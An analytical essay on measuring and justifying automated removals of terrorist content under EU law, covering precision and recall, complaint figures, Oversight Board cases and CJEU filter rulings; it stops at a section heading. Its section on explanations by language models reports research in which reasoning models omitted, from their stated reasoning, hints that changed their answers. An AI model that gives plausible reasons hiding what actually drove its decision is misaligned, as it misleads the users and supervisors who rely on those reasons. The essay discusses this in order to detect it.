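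Even a complete breakdown would omit Arabic, Turkish, Russian and Kurdish, since none of them is an official EU language. This is a serious gap for terrorist content. If 500,000 of the 10 million posts in the earlier example are in Arabic, and half of the 9,999 false positives are among them, then about 1% of harmless Arabic posts are wrongly removed, compared with 0.05% of harmless posts in other languages. The overall false positive rate is still 0.1%, so someone who sees only the average cannot tell that harmless Arabic posts are about nineteen times as likely to be removed.

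Something like this seems to have happened at Meta. According to internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen and cited by EFF, an American digital rights organisation, Meta's algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content "77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77% of the Arabic items the algorithms deleted were nonviolent, which is a precision of 23%. If 77% were instead the false positive rate, the algorithms would have deleted three in four harmless Arabic posts, which is hard to believe. A precision of 23% is still very bad, but it doesn't show how many Arabic posts the algorithms left alone.

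Better reporting will not fully solve the problem, because the labels may be worse in some languages. EFF cites a 2025 report in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, found inconsistencies, bias and inaccuracies in labelled datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili. This was partly because companies had hired few annotators who speak these languages. When a classifier is trained and tested on poor labels, repeating the annotators' mistakes raises its measured accuracy.

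### Who decides what is correct

Every formula above requires knowing which posts really are terrorist content. To establish this, people label a sample of posts, and the platform scores its software against their labels, called the "ground truth". If those people are the platform's ordinary reviewers, their decisions are treated as correct by definition. Suppose a reviewer sees only the thirty seconds of propaganda in the journalist's video and labels it terrorist content. The removal then counts as a true positive, and the classifier's measured precision goes up. A colleague who saw the same clip with the same instructions would probably agree, so a high rate of agreement between reviewers wouldn't reveal the mistake.

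A precision of 0.96 may thus mean only that reviewers agreed with the software 96% of the time. It can't show that they were right to agree or would have caught its errors. To measure the reviewers' accuracy, a provider needs more reliable labels than theirs, from people who have more time, know who posted the item and why, and haven't seen what the software or the reviewer decided.

The labels also depend on the standard that the annotators apply. Wei and colleagues point out that platforms have already turned their terms and conditions into instructions for moderators, whereas a legal definition would still need guidelines that a person without legal training could follow. This gives platforms a practical reason to test their software against their own rules. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts for praising a listed organisation, and 960 of them break its rule, but only 300 are terrorist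 content under the Regulation. Precision is 96% by the platform's standard and 30% by the legal one.

Some posts have no agreed label. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook called on it to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. Davy, a former data scientist in the trust and safety team of the design company Canva, reports in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that Facebook said ambiguous cases would complicate such figures. This objection has some merit. In the comment data that Wei and colleagues used, at least ten people rated each comment, and it counted as toxic if half of them thought so. With a stricter cut-off, fewer comments count as toxic, so the same filter's precision and recall change. But a platform could publish its results for several cut-offs, and Davy notes that Facebook was already using precision and recall internally.

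The expense of labeling is a better excuse for not measuring recall than for not measuring precision. To estimate precision, a provider takes a random sample of removed posts and has people label them. About 400 labels are enough to estimate precision to within five percentage points, whatever its true value. To estimate recall, the provider has to look for missed violations among the posts that stayed up. Wei and colleagues calculate that if one in 1,000 of these posts is a violation, people must label about 96,000 posts to estimate that share to within 20% of its value.

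Terrorist content is rarer still. In the example, almost ten million posts remain, of which 50 are terrorist content, and the same method would require people to label about 6.6 million posts. Wei and colleagues reduce this work by grouping the remaining posts by classifier score, so that people can concentrate on groups where violations are neither very rare nor very common. This reduced the number of labels needed by up to half in simulations and by 15% to 42% on six Reddit forums. Reductions of that size help a good deal with personal attacks but are not nearly enough for content as rare as terrorist posts.

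A provider can therefore realistically find out how many of its removals are wrong, at least by its own reviewers' standard. A precise claim that it catches 95% of terrorist content is more doubtful, because the provider has probably counted only the content it knew about.

Outsiders could label the posts themselves if they had access to them. Comparing a platform's transparency reports with its entries in the EU database is no substitute, since the platform wrote both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that this comparison tests whether the data are coherent, not whether they are accurate. It proposes also comparing the data with the underlying posts, which authorities and approved researchers can request under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act. The plan relies on AI to sort the posts by type of violation,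 so unless people also label a sample, it would measure how far two automated systems agree.

The UK has gone further than the EU in setting a standard for detection tools. In September 2026 the UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), where CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse. Ofcom, which had advised on the standards in May, backed a system in which auditors accredit the tools and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). How well accreditation ensures accuracy will depend largely on whether the auditors question the labels that developers used in their own tests.

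### Complaints as evidence of error

Evidence from complaints is easier to collect, because the Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to count complaints and their outcomes. Users also often know things that a reviewer doesn't, such as why they posted a video. Since the Act began to apply, users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

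A reversal rate covers only the decisions that users challenge, so a rate of 30% does not show that 30% of all moderation decisions are wrong. In the second half of 2024, users challenged 16 million removals by TikTok and Meta, and the companies reversed 35% of them, or 5.6 million. PPC Land's *European Commission dismisses censorship claims around Digital Services Act* wrongly presents this as more than a third of the companies' initial decisions. A year later, TikTok, Facebook and Instagram reported about 486 million own-initiative actions in six months. If the number was similar in 2024, the companies reversed roughly 1% of the total.

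Neither 1% nor 35% is the error rate, because users whose posts deserved removal and users whose posts didn't may complain at different rates. If platforms decided every complaint correctly, which is a generous assumption, and both groups were equally likely to complain, the Commission's 30% would mean that 30% of all decisions were wrong. If wronged users were ten times as likely to complain, the share would be about 4%. If they were half as likely, perhaps because habitual offenders are more used to dealing with moderators, it would be about 46%.

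The assumption that platforms decide complaints correctly is doubtful too. A second reviewer who doesn't read the journalist's explanation may repeat the first one's mistake, and the statistics will then count the removal as correct. Reviewers outside the platforms reverse decisions more often. The Commission reports that out-of-court settlement bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Those cases were probably unusual, since the users cared enough to pursue them.

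Changes over time are somewhat more informative than levels. Davy reports that Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million in a quarter. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful appeals more than doubled. Davy reads this as a sign of at least some increase in wrongful removals, which follows if users' habits and the handling of appeals stayed the same. He adds that nobody can derive Meta's precision from these figures, because willingness to appeal varies so much between people and groups. The experts of 2019 likewise advised Facebook to publish reversal rates, but not as its only public measure of accuracy.

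The numbers are far smaller for terrorist content. In 2025, hosting providers in Germany removed 10,562 items under specific measures, received 42 complaints and reinstated content in seven cases, according to the *Transparency Report as per Article 8 of the Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026) from the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator that supervises these measures. Users complained about roughly one removal in 250, and providers restored roughly one item in 1,500.

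These figures could come from providers that hardly ever made mistakes or from providers that were wrong about most removals. Seven users got their content back. At a precision of 99.9%, about eleven of the removals would have been wrong. At 8.7%, the precision of the classifier in the 10-million-post example, more than 9,600 would have been wrong, and about one wronged user in 1,400 would have complained and won.

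Users may be especially reluctant to complain about a removal when the company has linked them to terrorism. They may not want to draw more attention to the post, particularly since authorities can request access to removed material, as they did five times in Germany in 2025. This can deter a student or a refugee who shared a news clip, not only a recruiter. Other users may not notice the removal, may no longer care about the post or may not expect anyone to listen.

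The figures for the year before are also inconclusive. Providers removed 16,771 items in 2024, received 141 complaints and restored content in 20 cases, according to heise online's *Combating terrorism*. The following year, removals fell by 37% and complaints by 70%. The providers may have become more careful, or users may have found it harder or less worthwhile to complain.

The German removal orders show how misleading a reversal rate can be when few people object. The Bundeskriminalamt, the federal criminal police, issued 245 orders in 2025 and received objections to six. It withdrew all six, a reversal rate of 100%. This makes it harder to assume that the other 239 orders were right merely because nobody objected, but it does not show that they were wrong. For the 10,562 items that providers removed through their own measures, a random sample of 400, labelled by people who knew the context,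 would be better evidence of accuracy than all 42 complaints.

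## What makes a removal well-founded when context matters

A sample of removals, labelled by people who know the context, can show how often a provider is right, but a provider can be right about a post for a bad reason. Suppose a filter removes every post that contains the word "martyr" and the name of a listed armed group. One such post calls on readers to avenge a dead commander by attacking a police station. Removing it is accurate but not well-founded, because the same words occur in obituaries, court reports and messages from victims' relatives. The filter would have removed the post even if the author had deleted the threat and kept those words. The filter that removed every video showing a group's flag had the same flaw.

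Suppose a moderator reviews a clip of a preacher urging people to join the group, captioned "Listen to every word". She reads the replies and three months of the account's posts, finds no comment or criticism, and removes the clip. The account belongs to a teacher who had set the clip as homework for a class on propaganda and had explained the task only in the classroom. The removal is wrong, but it is well-founded because the moderator had a rule and relevant facts, and she looked for an innocent explanation where she could have expected to find one.

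A filter's precision measures how strong a reason a match gives for removing a post. If only 30 of every 100 posts with the filter's words incite violence, the provider has the same reason for the 30 correct removals as for the 70 wrong ones, so it can take no credit for the correct ones.

It is less clear whether a filter that is right 99 times out of 100 provides sufficient grounds for removal. Most people would accept that accuracy for spam, and a moderator who is right nine times out of ten would make more mistakes. But an author whose post is wrongly removed can't contest the decision by arguing with a percentage, and the filter's decision took no account of the facts that set her post apart, even if they were in the next sentence. Where purpose is part of the definition, as it is for terrorist content, a decision that ignores purpose lacks part of its ground, however accurate the filter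 is on average. How far a filter may nevertheless decide alone is a question for the courts.

### What the grounds have to include

A well-founded removal needs a rule, facts that bring the item under the rule, some consideration of the rule's exceptions, and reasons the user can contest. In *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the Oversight Board reviewed a removal that lacked at least one of these. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, and its rulings on individual posts bind the company.

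In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in India posted on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had announced the reopening of girls' schools in Afghanistan. A classifier flagged the post, and an Urdu-speaking reviewer removed it for praising a terrorist organisation. A second reviewer rejected the newspaper's appeal. Meta restored the post five weeks after the removal, when the Board had already selected the case, and accepted that its rules allowed reporting on such organisations.

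The post arguably fell under the rule against praising the Taliban, because Meta's definition of praise included speaking positively about a designated group. The reviewers seem to have missed the exception for reporting, but nobody can be sure, because Meta told the Board that it could not explain the two decisions. Moderators did not have to record any reason beyond the type of violation, so the newspaper had little to argue against except the word "praise".

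Meta also explained that it removes a post by default when the user's intention is unclear, and that it prefers reviewers not to infer intent. This leaves less room for reviewers' bias. But it also makes the absence of a stated purpose a ground for removal, and newspapers don't usually state that their purpose is to report.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights offers a test for such decisions. A restriction on expression must follow a clear and accessible rule, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The Covenant binds states, but the Board uses the same test to interpret Meta's voluntary human rights commitments. A rule fails the test if it gives the people who enforce it unfettered discretion, because removals are then arbitrary and depend on who reviews the post. Even a consistent removal can be arbitrary if the rule selects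 posts by a feature that has little to do with the harm it is meant to prevent. For example, the "martyr" filter is applied consistently but treats a grieving relative's post as recruitment.

### The statement of reasons

EU law is fairly detailed about the reasons a user should get. Under Article 17 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), the provider's statement of reasons must be "clear and specific" and cover:

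- the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territorial scope
- the facts and circumstances the provider relied on, including, where relevant, whether it acted on a notice or on its own initiative
- any use of automated means to find the item or to take the decision
- the legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it
- the ways in which the user can seek redress.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, calls this the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. But the prescribed content does not include exceptions. A provider could argue that it has complied if it explains why a post counts as praise and never mentions the exception for reporting, although an explanation of why the post breaks the rule is hardly complete without addressing that exception.

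The statement of reasons for a removal must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) points out that this standard has no benchmark, so each provider decides how much detail is enough. Most entries in the Commission's public database cite a violation of the provider's terms and little else. The database form encourages brevity because providers have to choose one of seventeen broad categories, three of them residual, while the fields for anything more specific are optional.

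The notice that the user receives may be more detailed than the database entry, which must not contain personal data. This detail would help the journalist from the earlier example, whose video about recruitment included thirty seconds of propaganda. If the provider writes only: "Your video violates our policy on dangerous organisations. We used automated means," she can only reply that she disagrees. It would be more useful for the provider to write: "From 0:40 to 1:10 your video shows footage published by a banned group. We found no commentary on the footage and no sign that your account reports news." She could then show that these findings are wrong by pointing to her voiceover and her press card.

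If a system removed the video because of a score of 0.96, the longer notice would be inaccurate, because the system didn't check for commentary or review the account.

### Explanations written by a language model

A language model could write the longer notice in seconds, and *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) lists drafting statements of reasons among the uses of such models in moderation. Whether the notice would show the real grounds depends first on how the provider sets up the system. If a classifier makes the decision and a language model then receives the post and the category, the language model has no information about what raised the score and can only argue for a decision the classifier has already made.

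An explanation is more likely to be true if the model that made the decision also writes it, but it can still be false. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 and the questions were not about moderation, so we can't infer much about a current moderation system from these percentages. But the results show that a model can explain its reasoning fluently and leave out what changed its answer.

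Article 17 refers to the facts and circumstances "relied on in taking the decision", so a reason composed afterwards may justify a removal and still be a false statement of what the provider relied on. Lawyers often defend a decision with better arguments than the official had in mind when making it, and such arguments can help show that a post should stay down. But they don't help a supervisor anticipate errors in later cases. If a model removes posts because they are in Arabic and explains each removal by citing an aggressive phrase, a supervisor who reads the explanations will look for the fault in the wrong place.

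A provider can fairly easily test whether the facts in a model's explanation affected its decision to remove a post. If the explanation is that the caption praised an attack, staff can replace the caption with a neutral one and run the model again. If the model still removes the post, the caption was not the deciding factor, or at least not the only one. Repeating this test on a few hundred posts would show how often the stated facts make a difference. It would not uncover every hidden influence, because staff can only vary the facts they think of.

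Plausible explanations can also affect people's own reasoning. Sekwenz and her co-authors asked 450 people to report illegal posts in a simulated feed and give their reasons. One group worked without help, another saw a single legal provision suggested by AI with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Compared with working alone, seeing the single suggestion did not improve the reasons people wrote and could make them worse. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision more often than those who saw a single suggestion. The participants were reporting posts, not moderating them, and the experiment did not test whether the rationales reflected the AI's real grounds. Still, the results are a reason for caution about having moderators sign statements drafted by a model.

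### What context is and where to find it

A fact is context for an item if it lies outside the item and if changing it, while leaving the item exactly as it is, could change the item's category. This definition is stricter and more useful than the common one, since people who say that moderation "needs context" often mean only that it is difficult. Under this definition, what counts as context depends on the rule being applied. The identity of the poster hardly affects the category of an image of child sexual abuse, but it can determine the category of a clip of a terrorist attack.

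The definition implies a limit on the accuracy of tools that examine only the uploaded file. Suppose people upload the same attack video 100 times, 80 times to celebrate the attack and 20 times to report or document it. Such a tool has to treat all the uploads alike, so it makes 20 mistakes if it removes them and 80 if it leaves them up. More training can't reduce the number below 20, because the file doesn't contain the information that separates the two groups. In general, if a share *p* of the uploads is lawful, the lowest possible error rate is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. The same limit applies to a moderator who sees only the file.

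To do better, a provider has to get the missing facts from somewhere, and it helps to sort them by where they are.

Some of the relevant context is elsewhere in the post or thread, such as in the caption, a linked article or the message being replied to. A provider already stores this material and can pass it to a model or a moderator, but often hasn't done so. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* describes an Instagram picture from Brazil that showed symptoms of breast cancer. A nudity classifier removed it even though the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. The context was available in the image itself, but the system failed to recognise what the words meant for the rule. After the Board's advice, Meta improved its detection of such text. In one 30-day period in 2023, the change helped send 2,500 items to human review that Meta's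 systems would previously have removed.

Other facts are in the account's history or profile. The Board describes a Polish post with a picture of a curtain in the colours of the transgender flag and text about curtains that hang themselves. Meta at first left it up. In their profile, the user admitted to being transphobic, which made an innocent reading much harder to believe. Context can show that a harmless-looking post is a violation, or that an apparent violation is harmless, so a provider that ignores it will leave up some posts it should remove and remove others it should leave up.

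The hardest facts to obtain are outside the platform, in current events, local politics and the way people use a language. The provider's database does not record that a phrase is a stock insult in one country's parliament. A moderator may know this from living there, and a language model may have learned it from its training data, unless the phrase acquired that meaning too recently to appear in the data.

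Much depends on purpose, but these places hold only evidence of it. Sometimes that evidence isn't enough and the user has to supply the rest, as the teacher with the homework clip would have had to do.

### One attack video, four people who post it

Suppose four people post the same two-minute video of an attack, filmed by the attacker. All four copies have the same hash, but under the European Union's terrorist content Regulation, the lawful decision on removal would not be the same for all of them.

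| Who posts it | Evidence of purpose | Where the evidence is | Likely legal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sympathiser | A caption calling the attack an example to follow, earlier praise for the group | Post and account | Terrorist content |
| A newspaper | The report around the clip, the paper's editorial responsibility | Post and outside the platform | Not terrorist content |
| An archive of war crimes | Catalogue notes, its methods, the courts or investigators it works with | Account, but mostly outside the platform | Probably not terrorist content |
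| A researcher | Analysis in the thread, a university post, publications | Thread and outside the platform | Not terrorist content |

Even the sympathiser's copy isn't terrorist content just because of what it shows. Under Article 2(7)(a), inciting material must advocate terrorist offences, directly or indirectly, and thereby cause a danger that someone may commit one. Recital 11 mentions spreading material that depicts an attack as a way of glorifying terrorism, which makes this easier to establish. The case is clear enough with the caption, but without it the provider would have to rely on the account's history, which a new account doesn't have.

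Article 1(3) protects a newspaper if its true purpose is journalism, but calling an account "news" doesn't establish that purpose. *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026), a study by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) based on interviews with authorities, providers and outside experts, reports that terrorist organisations run their own outlets and that some people disguise propaganda as journalism or education. A filter that exempted every account with "news" in its name would be easy to evade.

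The archive is the hardest of the four cases. Article 1(3) does not list preserving evidence as a purpose. An archive could argue that its work is research, or that documenting terrorist crimes helps to counter them, though the second argument is weaker if a regular army committed the crimes. It could also argue more simply that a catalogue entry advocates nothing and so never meets the definition in Article 2(7). In practice, though, an archive may upload hundreds of violent clips with only a date and a place as commentary, which looks a lot like a propaganda channel to a classifier, and perhaps to a moderator in a hurry.

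A mistake here can also be harder to undo. Under Article 6, a provider must keep removed terrorist content for six months, and longer only if an authority or court requests it for ongoing review proceedings. An archive that has no other copy and doesn't notice the removal in time could lose the evidence permanently.

An official told FRA of a video that would clearly have been terrorist content if a university had not shared it for teaching. Most interviewees, however, had little experience of applying Article 1(3). One official's approach to educational platforms was "we don't touch them, if we know them". Relying on known sources is a sensible shortcut and probably prevents many mistakes, but it doesn't protect less familiar ones, such as a doctoral student with a personal account or a new volunteer-run archive. One expert also feared that content from academics is more likely to be removed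 if people associate their names or languages with terrorism.

Hash matching removes all four copies, as the interviewees who worried about legitimate uses pointed out to FRA. A match is excellent evidence of what the file is, but the provider also needs evidence of what the person is doing with it. For the newspaper's copy, that evidence may be in the first line of the caption.

Some experts suggested defining terrorist content so narrowly that context no longer matters, for example as imagery of beheadings. This would make removal far more predictable, and a hash match would be sufficient grounds for it. But it would also mean deliberately removing newspapers', archives' and researchers' copies of such videos, rather than removing them by mistake.

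### Forty-five flags and a speech in parliament

The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024) shows what finding the relevant facts can require. In May 2023, a small Urdu-language news outlet posted a ten-minute video on Facebook of a Pakistani politician addressing parliament. He referred to what he called an ancient Egyptian tradition of sacrificing people to control the Nile's flooding. He also recalled saying that the country would not heal until public officials, including members of the military, were hanged, and he counted himself among the guilty.

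Between June and September, Meta's automated systems flagged the post 45 times as a possible violation of its rules on incitement. Two human reviewers disagreed about whether it broke those rules. The account was in Meta's cross-check programme, which gives some users an extra layer of review, so the post stayed online until policy and subject matter experts had examined it. They decided it broke no rule. Meta referred the case to the Board, which agreed.

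If the 45 flags were all reactions to the same talk of hanging, the repeated flags added little to the case for removal. The experts and the Board considered the whole speech, not just its most violent sentence, and the caption, which reported a strong reaction without endorsing the speaker. Meta also noted that the outlet had no ties to the politician and no history of posting content that incited violence. Other facts came from outside the platform: the politician's reputation as a moderate, the state of the country after the arrest of the former prime minister Imran Khan, and specialists' advice that Pakistani politicians commonly use this sort of language.

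These facts supported two separate reasons for leaving the post up. Meta's rules allowed people to share threats to raise awareness of them, and the speech contained no credible threat. To check the second point, the Board used six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a UN text on incitement to hatred: the context, the speaker, the intent, the content of the speech, its reach and the likelihood of imminent harm. A reviewer who has only the video can judge only the content with much confidence.

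The decision was well-founded, but the process was less reassuring. When the outlet posted the video, the awareness-raising exception appeared only in Meta's internal guidelines, so the outlet could not have known that it applied. The post stayed up after the second reviewer found against it because the account was on Meta's cross-check list. The Indian newspaper that reported on the Taliban had also once been on that list, but was not when Meta removed its post. If an ordinary user had shared the Pakistani speech, the second reviewer's finding could well have led to its removal.

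### The word "shaheed"

The Oversight Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, an advisory opinion from March 2024, concerns a rule that produced bad removals even when Meta applied it correctly. In the Taliban and Pakistani cases, the rules were tolerable but hard to apply. "Shaheed" is an Arabic honorific, often translated as "martyr", which other languages have borrowed. People use it for those who die in the service of a cause, for victims of violence or disasters, and as a personal name. Meta treated it as praise whenever it referred to someone on the company's list of dangerous individuals, and removed the post even if it was a news report. The company thought the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms.

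One of the Board's examples is a resident who complains about the condition of a local road that is named after a listed person and has the honorific in its name. Meta's rule required the complaint to be removed. The post fell under the rule and there was no exception to consider, so Meta's audits would have counted the removal as accurate. Yet removing the complaint does nothing to prevent violence. Checking decisions against the provider's own rule can't expose this kind of failure, because the fault is in the rule.

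The Board recommended that Meta remove such references only when the post breaks another rule or includes one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a statement of intent or a call to carry or use one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Even then, it said, Meta should allow reporting, neutral discussion and condemnation. This is a clever compromise between a blanket ban and an open-ended inquiry into motives, since a model or a moderator can look for all three signals in the post itself. It still requires judgement, and Meta replied that at scale it may be difficult to tell whether a post that calls a listed man "shaheed" and shows him holding a gun is neutral discussion.

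A minority of the Board disagreed. Some would have kept the ban because terrorist organisations do use the word to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others thought there was too little data on either the harm or the wrongful removals to justify relaxing the rule. The data were thin. In research after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, only two of more than 12,000 public posts with the word supported Hamas. But the researchers could see only posts that Meta had left up, and nearly all of these described Palestinian casualties without mentioning a listed person or group. The finding shows that the word is usually innocent, but it is much weaker evidence about the posts that the ban covered.

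Meta tested the three signals on real posts and committed in July 2024 to adopting the recommendation in full, according to Meta's *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*. The Board's data team found that the number of daily posts with the word and more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5% after the change, according to Meta's *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse*. This suggests that the old rule had suppressed a good deal of widely read speech, though news events could account for some of the increase, and the figure doesn't measure how many of the additional posts glorified anyone.

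### People disagree about context too

A person may still judge badly. Two reviewers disagreed about the Pakistani speech, and two others agreed about the Taliban report but were both wrong. The Board's own members disagreed about "shaheed" after more than a year of work, and an official told FRA that experts from different countries may see the same content differently. One could argue that if people find context so hard, the need for it is no reason to prefer them to machines.

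The objection is right that the need for context determines which facts a decision has to take into account, but not who or what should weigh them. A moderator who sees only thirty seconds of video is no better placed than a hash list. A language model that receives the whole thread and the account's history may well do better than that moderator. Finding out how much human checking improves results in practice requires experiments.

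The disagreements in these cases have different causes. The reviewers of the Pakistani speech may have differed because one of them knew or noticed something that the other didn't. More facts can resolve that kind of dispute, and Meta's experts did resolve this one. The Board's members had the same research on "shaheed" but disagreed about how much lawful speech is worth losing to reduce an uncertain danger. More detail about a particular post would not have resolved that disagreement. Someone with the authority to decide such a question has to settle it publicly in the rule before moderators or models apply it. Otherwise each reviewer decides it privately, and whether a user's post stays up depends on who reviews it.

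Some posts' purpose remains unclear even after a proper look at the evidence, and a provider needs a default for these. Meta's default in the Taliban case was removal. A provider designated under the terrorist content Regulation would have trouble defending that choice, because its safeguards must avoid removing material that is not terrorist content, and an unclear post may be such material. The provider could argue that the Regulation also requires its measures to be effective, and that some of the unclear posts will be propaganda. This argument is stronger for a video of an attack from an hour ago than for a complaint about a road.

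## What courts allow a filter to decide alone

The leading EU judgments on filters concern copyright and defamation rather than terrorism. In them, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) distinguishes content that a machine may block from content that a person must assess first. It relies on Article 11 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects freedom of expression, and on the ban on general monitoring. This ban stops member states from requiring hosting providers to watch everything their users store, or to search it for signs of illegality. It was in Article 15(1) of the e-Commerce Directive of 2000 and is now in Article 8 of the Digital Services Act. It does not cover monitoring "in a specific case", such as a search for one particular item.

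### Three judgments

SABAM, a Belgian company that manages the rights of composers and publishers, went to court in 2009 to stop the social network Netlog from making SABAM's repertoire available without permission. Netlog replied that it could comply only by filtering most of what its users stored, at its own expense and for an unlimited time. In *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the CJEU held that EU law does not allow a court to order such a filter. Netlog would have had to find the files likely to contain protected works, determine which of them were unlawful, and block those (paragraph 36). The order would have required general monitoring (paragraph 38) and seriously interfered with Netlog's freedom to do business (paragraph 46).

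According to paragraph 50, which concerns users, the filter "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content", because whether content is lawful also depends on copyright exceptions, which vary between member states, and on whether a work is in the public domain. A song's fingerprint does not show whether an exception applies or whether the song is in the public domain.

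The second case concerned a Facebook post about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the Green party's group in the Austrian parliament. In April 2016, a user shared an article with her photograph and added a comment that the Austrian courts found defamatory. Facebook did not remove it when she asked. A Vienna court then ordered the company to stop publishing photographs of her alongside the same assertions, verbatim or in equivalent words. Austria's supreme court asked whether EU law allowed such an order.

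A filter may decide alone within limits, according to the CJEU's *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019). The case was specific because a court had examined a Facebook comment and declared it illegal (paragraph 35). In such a case, a judge may order the host to remove identical content, whoever posted it (paragraph 37). The order may also cover equivalent content, since a user could otherwise evade it by changing a few words (paragraph 41). But the message must be essentially unchanged, and the order must identify specific elements, such as the name of the person concerned. Differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment" (paragraph 45).

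To find every identical copy, Facebook had to compare all its users' posts with the original, which is about as much scanning as SABAM wanted from Netlog. But Facebook only had to recognise a message that a court had already ruled on, whereas Netlog would have had to decide for itself which uses were unlawful, including uses of works that did not yet exist.

In the third case, Poland challenged a law rather than an injunction. It asked the Court to annul the rule in Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive that makes large sharing platforms liable for infringing uploads unless, among other things, they make "best efforts" to keep out works that rightholders have identified. No provision mentions filters, but *Algorithmic Enforcement of Copyright* (Homar, 2023) explains that platforms use them because of the financial risk.

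In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the CJEU rejected Poland's action but accepted much of its description of how the law works. Platforms in practice have to review uploads in advance and need automated tools to do it, and nobody at the hearing could name an alternative (paragraphs 53 and 54). The court found that this limits freedom of expression and that the limitation is attributable to the legislature (paragraphs 55 to 58). It upheld the law because of its safeguards. Under Article 17(7), cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not prevent lawful uploads from being available, including those that quote, criticise or parody a work.

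Under paragraph 78, a platform must make its best efforts to block infringements, but for lawful uploads the directive prescribes "a specific result to be achieved". Paragraph 85 therefore excludes measures that filter and block lawful content at upload. Paragraph 86 repeats the test from *SABAM* and treats a filter that fails it as incompatible with freedom of expression. Paragraph 90 adds the limit from *Glawischnig-Piesczek* that nobody can require a platform to block content if finding it unlawful would take an independent assessment of the content, the rightholder's information and any exceptions.

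### The argument, premise by premise

Together the judgments suggest the following argument:

1. A filter may block content alone only where no independent assessment is needed to establish that the content is unlawful.
2. Some categories of content always need such an assessment.
3. Automated blocking in those categories therefore requires something more than the filter.

Some of the passages cited for the first premise do not fully support it. *Glawischnig-Piesczek* and paragraph 90 of the Polish case limit what a state may demand of a host, but they do not forbid a host to go further on its own initiative. Paragraphs 85 and 86, which contain the objection to the filter itself, do apply to the measures that platforms take. But these paragraphs include the word "adequately", and paragraph 93 describes complaint procedures for lawful content that platforms block by mistake despite the safeguards.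 The CJEU evidently expected some mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to achieve a result.

One way to reconcile the passages is to look at which mistakes a filter makes. A filter that wrongly blocks one parody in 200 still distinguishes parodies from piracy, though imperfectly. If a filter blocks every upload containing a long enough match, it doesn't distinguish them at all, yet its overall error rate could be tiny if few people post parodies. On this reading, a low overall error rate cannot excuse a filter that always blocks one protected use. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, similarly concludes that a filter must be able to recognise lawful content and not block it automatically. The Court gave no figure for how many scattered errors are acceptable.

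The second premise is too broad if it refers to whole categories of content. As Homar notes, someone who uploads an entire film without changes will generally infringe copyright, and a machine can detect that easily. But twelve seconds of the same film in a review may be a lawful quotation. Whether an upload needs an assessment therefore depends on the item and how it is used, not just on the area of law. A filter can sometimes detect that an upload needs an assessment the filter cannot make, for instance when the match covers only a small part of the upload.

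Whether a better model would change the premise depends on what counts as an independent assessment, and the CJEU left room for two answers. Under paragraph 46 of *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the host need not make one "since the latter has recourse to automated search tools and technologies". Taken literally, this means that anything software can do reliably is not an assessment, so every advance in language models would increase what a state may order. For example, a current model can recognise a paraphrased accusation that a keyword search would have missed in 2019.

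But the rest of the reasoning depends on who has judged the content. A court had already declared the comment illegal, so Facebook did not have to form its own view of the law. A platform that uses a model to decide whether a clip is a parody is forming its own view, however accurate the model is. This second answer also fits the Polish case better, because the assessment there is independent in the sense that the platform itself would have to apply the exceptions.

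If that is right, better models do not expand what a state may require, though they may expand what a provider can lawfully choose to do. A model that receives the caption and the commentary may adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content where a fingerprint cannot. Even an excellent model will fail when its input lacks the decisive fact, as with the teacher's homework clip.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't specify that a person must check each item before it is blocked. The safeguards in the Copyright Directive include complaints, human review, out-of-court settlement and access to a court. Paragraph 93 of the Polish judgment makes it difficult for a platform to block everything doubtful and rely on complaints to correct mistakes, because it treats these procedures as additional to the protection of lawful uploads. Poland had also argued that content can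 lose its interest and informative value while its author waits. An upload that needs an assessment therefore has to be assessed first or stay online until somebody has assessed it.

### Whether the rulings carry over to terrorist content

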